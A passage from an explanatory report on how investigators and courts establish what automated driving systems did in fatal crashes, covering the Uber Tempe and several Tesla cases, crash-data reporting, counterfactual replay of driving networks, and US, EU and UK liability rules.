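Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine which way she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

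Uber's self-driving system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within Uber's braking limits, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

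Investigators can also use the log to estimate the last moment at which the car could have stopped in time. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a stop from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car was still about 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so it had room to stop. It had already detected the pedestrian but predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

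Uber fixed this specific fault by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. A strict end-to-end network would have left no list of changing classifications.

The log doesn't show what in the lidar data made the software change "bicycle" to "unknown object" 1.5 seconds before impact. A slight communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took over. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause, rather than the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

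### Katy: the accelerator pedal

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software (FSD) was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). Less than a month later, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported, based on electronic data recovered from the car, that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

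If the pedal data are accurate, the driver set the speed, and the network's output hardly matters. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where cars had to turn right. At 70 mph, a turn with a 15-metre radius requires nearly 7 g of lateral acceleration. Ordinary tyres can provide about 1 g, so no driving network could have made the turn.

The preliminary report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver may have mistaken it for the brake, fallen ill or wanted to go faster. The network could still have contributed if something it did just beforehand, such as slowing for no reason, led the driver to accelerate. The headline of Condon's article overstates the evidence by saying that a human was steering, because NTSB mentioned only the accelerator.

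A similar crash a month earlier shows how much the pedal data matter. In May 2026 a Model 3 left a street in Clute, Texas, and crashed into an empty swimming pool complex, killing its 23-year-old driver. Police thought the driver had had a medical episode. Electrek found a federal report in which Tesla recorded driver assistance as engaged and the speed as 104 mph (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*).

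Electrek suggests that the driver could have fallen ill and pressed the accelerator, which would be consistent with both accounts. The reported speed could also be wrong, because carmakers report it themselves. NTSB published the pedal position for the Katy crash, but for the Clute crash the public knows only the speed and that driver assistance was on.

### The two freeway stops

The network's choice may matter much more in two October 2025 crashes that killed drivers whose Teslas had stopped on freeways. On 6 October, at about 9:25 pm, a truck clipped a 2020 Model 3 that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another truck. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

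The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped, and news reports at the time didn't mention driver assistance. The connection to driver assistance became public in August 2026, when Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, did the same for the crash in Mesa.

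Tesla files these reports under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. According to Electrek, the order required carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. In 2025 NHTSA dropped the requirement for Level 2 crashes where towing was the only reason to report.

In both reports, Tesla listed the system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. But it redacted its description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling all three confidential business information. So the public can't tell whether the cars were running FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older system for keeping a car in its lane and at a safe distance. If they were running Autopilot, we may learn nothing about end-to-end driving from these crashes.

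Electrek suggests two explanations for the Florida stop. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a long-standing complaint about Teslas known as phantom braking. Or the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system was controlling the car. Assistance systems commonly stop the car if the driver becomes unresponsive, which can leave it in a traffic lane.

If "Verified Engaged" uses the same 30-second window as the order, the driver could also have switched the system off by braking shortly before the crash. Stopping from 65 mph at a moderate 4 m/s² takes about seven seconds, which leaves time in that window for the car to stand still and a truck to reach it.

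Tesla's data could probably separate these cases. A press on the brake pedal would point to the driver. Repeated warnings followed by a gradual stop would point to an unresponsive driver. Sudden braking on an empty road, with no warning and no foot on the brake, would point to the software. Investigators would need to ask why the network braked only in this last case. Tesla's reports indicate that it holds recorder data and telematics (data the car sends over the mobile network) from both cars.

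### How much the federal reports reveal

According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, and redacted the description in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla has argued that publishing the details would cause it financial harm.

Teslas probably drive many more miles with driver assistance on than other cars do, so the totals don't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous. But the number of reports is growing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal.

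Electrek identifies individual crashes from the fields that Tesla leaves visible, such as the city, month, car model and time. It converts the time to the local time zone, compares it with police and news reports, and checks that no other crash that month fits. In the Florida case, Tesla's time was within minutes of the time in the other reports. By mid-October, Electrek had linked nine fatal crashes to Tesla's reports. The method is sensible, though Electrek is openly critical of Tesla's secrecy.

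In some of these crashes, the car's behaviour suggests which software was running. In Batavia, Illinois, a Model Y turning left at an intersection hit a pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. In Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old driver. Turning at intersections and handling stop signs are more typical of FSD than of basic Autopilot. If FSD was making those decisions, the most important question is why it went ahead, and the public reports don't contain the answer.

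In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches. The public can't tell which of the two systems was on in these crashes either.

The redactions apply to the public copies, so NHTSA can see more. It has used reports filed under the order to open investigations, including one into traffic violations by FSD, for which it also cited media reports. Police officers and families may see much less. Electrek has filed requests to find out whether Tesla gave police its raw data or only its own interpretation. If police have only a statement that the system was engaged, they can't check when it switched on or off.

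Crash reports can also arrive months after the crash. NHTSA lists a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported on 27 June 2024. A maker may not learn of a crash right away, so the delay alone doesn't prove that Tesla broke the order. Tesla began developing the update to its poor-visibility warnings the day after it filed the report. If the report prompted that work, an earlier report might have led to an earlier update.

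### What the UN rules add

The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 require cars at Level 3 and above to have a data storage system for automated driving, which must save more than speed and pedal positions when an event triggers it. In April, a correction to the draft global technical regulation made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* notes that the drafters then changed the recording specifications in the companion Regulation No. 185 before the June vote. The details may therefore differ between the two regulations.

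Seven seconds of images would show the whole dusk collision. The pedestrian stepped out less than three seconds before impact, so the images would include about four seconds of the approach. Investigators could see whether a parked van hid the pedestrian, how bright the street was and whether another car distracted the driver, but they still wouldn't know why the network braked late.

The United States is unlikely to adopt the global regulation into national law, so American investigators will probably keep relying on the crash-reporting order, the basic recorder and whatever data manufacturers choose to save.

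### What a faithful replay needs

Investigators could use counterfactual replay to find out why the network braked late, but only if a replay with nothing changed reproduces what happened on the road. A replay can fail to do this for several reasons.

**The original video.** According to Elluswamy's figures, Tesla's network uses about 30 seconds of video, so a seven-second clip lacks more than three quarters of the network's input. Uncompressed, at 12 bits a pixel, 30 seconds from all the cameras would take up about 57 gigabytes. Compression could shrink that a hundredfold, but it often removes faint differences in dark areas, which the network may have used to detect a dark coat.

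The Tempe investigation shows that recorded video can be misleading. The pedestrian became visible on the recordings only about two seconds before impact. When NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night, they could see considerably better than the video from the fleet-monitoring camera suggested. A network tested on that video might miss a pedestrian it would have detected through the car's own sensors.

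A replay needs the same navigation route, speed and sound as the original drive, as well as the same video. If the driver chose a more or less cautious driving style, that has to match too. With the right video but the wrong route, the replay might plan a turn that the original network never planned.

Investigators may need more than a version number to identify the exact weights a car was running, because cars with different computers can run different networks under the same number. The safest check is a hash, a short code computed from the weights file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If the car recorded the hash at the time of the crash, investigators could confirm that the maker had given them the right file.

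To reproduce a network's decision, investigators may need the same hardware the car used. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they could change the decision when a network is almost evenly split between braking and driving on.

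A replay has to reproduce the timing of the original drive. A new frame arrives every 28 milliseconds, and if the car's computer was busy and skipped one, the replay has to skip it too. The log therefore needs to record when the cameras took each frame, which frames the network used, and when it used them.

The best test of a replay is to compare its commands with the ones the car recorded, which in the dusk case cover about 65 frames. If the commands match on every frame, investigators can change the scene with some confidence. If the replayed network brakes after 1.2 seconds instead of 1.8, the replay is missing something, and any explanation based on it could be wrong. If the car never saved its commands, investigators can compare only the speed and braking, which is a much weaker check.

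### Who has to keep the material for a replay

The American recorder rule doesn't require manufacturers to keep video, network outputs or weights. The crash-reporting order requires only a report, which contains far less than investigators would need for a replay. The UN rules for automated driving will require some images, but there is no sign that they will also require the weights.

UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, comes closest. It requires makers to keep a register of the software versions in each type of vehicle, with data for checking that the software hasn't changed. The register could help investigators confirm that they have the right file, but it's no use if the maker no longer has the file. The United States doesn't apply the regulation.

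Makers have reason to keep this material because engineers use recordings of old failures to test new versions. NHTSA can also demand information during an investigation, and courts can order companies to preserve evidence. But these demands usually come after the crash, when the car may already have discarded the video or installed an update, so what a car must save should be decided before it goes on sale.

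### Reading the data without the maker

Investigators sometimes get data from a Tesla without relying on the company. In 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, announced that it had decrypted the driving logs stored in Tesla cars. The logs included speed, steering angle and pedal use, and some went back more than a year. Security researchers have since shown that someone with physical access to Tesla's driving computer can break into it and copy what it stores.

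Independent extraction is most useful as a check on the maker. If the company gives police a summary, a laboratory can compare it with the original entries to see whether anything is missing. Extraction can also recover data when the maker won't cooperate or the car never uploaded them. Investigators have to act quickly and keep the car from connecting to the internet, because an update could replace the software that was running at the time of the crash.

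Recovering data from a crashed car takes rare skills and a computer that survived the crash, and a method that works on one generation of cars may fail on the next. Investigators also can't recover video or network outputs that the car never saved. Even with a copy of the weights, researchers would need the original inputs and suitable hardware to run a faithful replay. According to Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*, an Australian judge in a lawsuit over phantom braking has suggested that an independent auditor examine Tesla's internal engineering systems, where much of this material is likely to be.

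## What courts can establish

A court has to decide who pays, which can be easier than finding out why a network braked late. After the collision at dusk, the pedestrian's family could sue the maker, and the driver if there was one. They would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the death. A civil court requires only that each of these be more likely than not, a much lower standard than the 95% confidence that statisticians often want for a failure rate.

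### What a claimant has to prove

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Tesla (2025) set out both in a post-trial motion in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in 2019.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. The family would need the video, the speed data and evidence of what buyers expect, including the company's advertising, but not an explanation of why the network acted as it did. Some states limit the test for complex products. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that juries may use it only where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. The family might not be able to use the test there, because few jurors know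 from experience how soon a car should brake itself for a pedestrian in a dark coat.

Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Showing this can depend on why the network braked late. In the dusk replay, engineers could not tell whether the network barely registered dark figures or had copied drivers who braked late for them. Either way, the company sold a car that braked late. But if the family argues that the company should have trained the network on more dusk footage, they need to know which explanation is right, because more footage of drivers who brake late would not help.

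A claim for failure to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known, so internal test results showing that the car brakes late for pedestrians in dark clothing would be better evidence than the policy's weights. Companies have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and in a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that everyone knows a driver must watch the road. That is true, but a driver may not know that the car brakes later for some pedestrians than for others.

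The claimant must also prove causation. In the dusk case, much of the proof is a calculation showing that hard braking within 1.5 seconds would have stopped the car in time. If the car had a supervising driver, a jury could find that the defect and the driver's inattention both caused the crash and divide the fault between them.

Many states also let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident ordinarily happens only when something is wrong with the product. This rule would help someone whose car swerved into a wall on a clear, empty road. It would help the pedestrian's family less, because drivers also hit pedestrians at dusk in cars that have no defect.

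### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides* shows how these tests work, although it concerned older Autopilot software and not an end-to-end network. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that McGee was on the phone trying to book a flight, dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

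McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's cruise control. Tesla said that made McGee the sole cause of the crash. The claimants argued that the design was defective in three ways:

- Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without cross traffic, but nothing in the car enforced this.
- It did too little to keep the driver's attention. It judged attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. After repeated warnings it locked the driver out, but the driver could end the lockout by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had been locked out 23 times in three months, once on the same trip as the crash.
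- Its automatic braking and collision warnings didn't respond to a vehicle outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

Tesla answered that the car matched or exceeded the industry's standards in 2019. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. According to Tesla's motion, more than 70 models offered driver assistance that year, but only one, a Cadillac, restricted where drivers could use it, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. No car on sale would have braked for the Tahoe, and braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms.

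This is a strong answer to the braking claim. It's weaker against the claim about lockouts, because a longer lockout needed no new sensor or scientific advance. One of the claimants' experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but the judge left the question to the jury.

None of these claims required anyone to explain the internal workings of a neural network. The first two were about the limits Tesla placed around Autopilot, and claimants could make the same arguments about an end-to-end system.

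### The missing crash data

The jury also heard a long dispute about data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that moments after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on the servers too.

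About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data but said it was corrupted. For years Tesla told the claimants it did not have the snapshot.

In 2024 the claimants got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger an update that would overwrite the evidence. After the two sides agreed terms, the hacker searched a forensic copy and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

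The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, the car would cover 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds. If it had started braking at 8 m/s² when it detected the vehicle, it would have needed about 157 feet to stop. If it had started braking only when it detected the pedestrian, it would still have been going about 32 mph at impact.

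Tesla's lawyer said the snapshot proved that an attentive driver had time to react, while the claimants said it proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Tesla replied in its motion that the detection came from "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and "could neither brake nor steer". The maker of an end-to-end car could likewise argue that a side output that showed the pedestrian in time did not control the car, and the claimant would need tests on the network itself to rebut this.

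Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay what the claimants had spent to recover them. Under federal rules, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the data. Joel Smith, one of Tesla's lawyers, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that the same recovery method would not work on data from a new crash.

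### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

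McGee had already settled with the claimants separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom denied Tesla's request for a new trial or a smaller award, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending.

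The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Tesla argues that Florida allows them only for conduct close to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeals court rejected them on very similar evidence in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes a similar case. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment reversed. If it isn't, Electrek reports, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

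The Chamber also argues in its brief that the verdict will discourage safety features, because Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out of the car. This concern is fair for the claim that Autopilot should have braked for vehicles outside its lane. But Tesla could also have reduced its liability by keeping Autopilot off roads it was not designed for.

### Suits over end-to-end FSD

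The family of the woman killed in her home in Katy, Texas, sued Tesla and the driver in June 2026, four days after the crash. The family accuses both of negligence, according to ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026). *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) describes the suit as a case about defective driver-assistance design. The car was a 2025 Model 3, so its version of FSD would have been end-to-end.

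Before the family had any crash data, Elluswamy posted on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that the car had reached 73 mph. The family's lawyer, Ryan Zehl, said Tesla clearly had the data and added, "We don't have it. We will request it." Tesla could therefore publish its reading of the evidence before the family could check it.

Federal investigators' preliminary findings later matched Elluswamy's account of the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the driver told police about passing out, but that investigators found phone searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter.

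The Next Web concluded that the finding clears FSD in this crash. The finding makes a claim about the network's driving very difficult, but the family could still argue that the car should not accelerate to 70 mph on a residential street just because someone floors the pedal, or that it should detect an unconscious driver. McGee was also pressing the accelerator in his crash, but the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. Texas requires proof of a safer alternative design in such cases, so the family would need to show that a workable limit on acceleration would probably have prevented the death.

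In other suits, courts may examine the network itself. Electrek (2026) reports that relatives sued in January 2026 over a Model X that allegedly veered into oncoming traffic, killing a family of four. If the car was running an end-to-end version of FSD, the claimants would have good reason to ask why it steered as it did.

Many cases end before a court can answer such questions. Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot suits in the months after the *Benavides* verdict, according to Electrek, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another in September. The Ninth Circuit dismantled a class action that owners had brought over Tesla's claims about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. That case was about advertising, so it would probably have revealed little about how the network drives. No claimant appears to have publicly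 reported obtaining the weights of a Tesla driving network.

### Giving experts access to a network

A company cannot withhold evidence in a lawsuit just because it contains trade secrets. In federal court, each side can demand relevant material if the burden is proportionate to the case, but a judge can allow only outside lawyers and approved experts to see the secrets. In software disputes, experts often read the code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

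That method worked in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over unintended acceleration. The software expert Michael Barr studied Toyota's engine-control code under such restrictions and told the jury how the throttle could stay open if one program task failed. Koopman also testified for the plaintiffs. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation.

An expert would learn almost nothing from reading the network's billions of weights. The expert needs to run a counterfactual replay, so a useful court order would cover the weights, the software that runs the network and the recorded video. It would also require both sides to make a forensic copy before anyone switches on the car's computer.

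The two sides may then argue over who runs the tests. If the company runs them, it can keep the weights in-house, but it sees the claimant's questions in advance and controls the equipment. If the claimant's expert runs them, the company risks a leak of its most valuable software. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, who could first confirm that the replay matches the recorded drive and then run a list of tests from both sides. This would be expensive, and a family without wealthy lawyers might not be able to pay its share.

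Well-designed tests would also help an expert's opinion survive a challenge. Federal judges must exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on reliable methods. In *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida partly granted both sides' motions to exclude the other's expert evidence, and Tesla still argued after the trial that the claimants' experts had merely speculated. Replay results would help an expert answer that charge.

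For many claims, ordinary company records, which lawyers and jurors can read, would be more useful than the weights. A bug report about dark coats could show that the company knew of the problem, and a regression test could show that an earlier version had braked in time.

### What counts as a safer design

An expert can often draw a safer version of a mechanical part. A claimant suing over a trained network can propose several kinds of safer version, some much easier to prove than others.

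| Proposed alternative | What the family would have to show | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data | A retrained network would have braked in time | It would have driven worse elsewhere |
| A runtime checker | The checker would have detected the pedestrian | It would also have braked for no reason |
| Another version of the network | That version brakes in time in the same scene | It was not ready before the crash |
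| Limits on use, or stricter driver monitoring | FSD would have been off, or the driver watching | The driver would have crashed anyway |

It is hardest to prove that different training data would have prevented the crash. Outside experts rarely have the data or computing power to retrain the network. Even if they did, they would have to show that the new version was still safe in other situations. The company could reasonably object that it wasn't, since retraining often makes a network worse at something else. A judge could order the company to do the retraining itself, but such an order would be unusual and expensive to carry out.

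Another version of the network is the easiest alternative design to test, because the company already has it. But federal courts don't allow evidence of a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because that could discourage repairs. They can allow it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company denies it. The rule doesn't cover repairs made before the accident. If the company had already sent a better version to half its fleet when the pedestrian was hit, the family could use that version as the safer design and ask why this car didn't have it yet.

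Software updates also complicate the state-of-the-art rule. Florida tells juries to judge a product by what was known when it was made, but a car built in 2024 may be running weights from last month, and it isn't settled which date should count. The later date seems fairer for a claim about the weights, because the company chose to send them, while the build date makes more sense for a claim about missing lidar.

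### Judging the computer as a driver

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose a test that would avoid much of this. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they suggest that courts compare what the car did with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. If the car did at least as well, nobody would be liable for its driving. If it did worse and caused harm, the manufacturer would be liable, much as a negligent driver would be.

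Under this rule, a family would not need to find a defect in the network or propose another design. When a human driver runs a red light, a court doesn't ask how the driver's brain works. The case would depend on the video, the speed data and testimony about human drivers, all of which cost far less than a study of the network's weights.

The outcome of the dusk case would still be uncertain, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether a careful person would have noticed a dark coat and braked within 1.5 seconds. If the jury decided that most people would have needed two seconds, the family would lose, even if a car with lidar would have stopped easily. A human standard is too low for a machine that can do better than people, so claimants should keep the option of suing over a defective product as well.

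Other scholars would judge the whole fleet instead of each crash. Mark Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, suggests that a company should meet its design duty if testing before sale shows that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. The argument is that a network will make different mistakes from people, so a company judged crash by crash would pay for every crash a person would have avoided, even if its cars had prevented a thousand deaths.

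Koopman and Widen consider fleet averages a poor guide in individual cases, partly because an average can hide added danger for a vulnerable group. Their rule is also closer to how the law treats people, since thirty years of careful driving don't excuse a driver who carelessly hits someone. The fleet approach depends on proof that a car is twice as safe, and for deaths that proof is very hard to get before the car goes on sale.

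The proposal works best when nobody in the car is supposed to be driving. In a Level 2 car, the human is also meant to be an attentive driver, so a jury would have to compare both the human and the driving system with the standard, and would still have to divide the fault between them, as the jury did in *Benavides*.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union addresses the claimant's lack of evidence differently in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Under the 1985 directive, the injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and had no special right to the company's evidence.

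In the dusk case, the new rules would work roughly as follows:

1. The family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the video and the police report.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and must take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, so handing over a file of weights might not be enough.
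3. If the company doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it, but the family still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the family shows that these are likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's introduction adds that people suing over an AI system don't have to explain its particular characteristics to show that they face excessive difficulty. A family could therefore get help proving their case without understanding the network. But they would still have to show that a defect is likely, and the directive doesn't specify how likely. Showing that the car braked late once for someone in a dark coat might not persuade a judge, but a replay in which it brakes on time for a light coat probably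 would. The disclosure rules could help the family get that replay.

The directive also makes companies responsible for defects caused by software updates they control, or by failing to supply an update needed for safety. In most countries, they can still avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The company might try this defence for a very rare failure, but it would be hard to use for late braking that a staged test at dusk would have revealed.

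Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws the directive requires. If a country is late, claimants can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. A Tesla sold in the Netherlands before the deadline generally stays under the old rules. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. Lawyers will probably argue over whether retraining the driving network counts as one.

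### Britain's approach

In Britain, someone harmed by a self-driving car may not need to sue the manufacturer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Any dispute about the network would then be between the insurer and the carmaker, both of which can afford experts.

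The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on this and requires a company to take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard close to Koopman and Widen's. The Act also makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information. It creates inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety and have no role in assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

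Neither Act's special rules help someone hit by a supervised Level 2 car, because the law still treats the human as the driver. The victim would normally claim against that driver, whose insurer would pay if the driver was at fault.

### Evidence that a machine generates

Suppose that just before a crash, a car saves a sentence stating that the pedestrian stepped out too late for the car to stop. The company might want to show this sentence to the jury. American hearsay rules restrict statements by people who are not in court to testify, but they generally don't cover a machine's output, even though nobody can cross-examine the network.

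In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed rule of evidence, Rule 707, for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The machine's output would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony whenever an expert's testimony to the same effect would. The party offering it would need to show that the output rests on enough data and that a reliable method produced it. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, which might include a speed sensor but surely not a driving network.

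To get the sentence about the pedestrian admitted, the company would need evidence that the network's stated reasons match what controls its braking. Tests of current models have given mixed results, so a judge would have good grounds to exclude it. Critics of the proposal say that judges can exclude unreliable output under existing rules, and that a special rule might encourage parties to offer machine evidence without an expert to explain it.

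The public comment period for proposed Rule 707 ended in February 2026. The rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.
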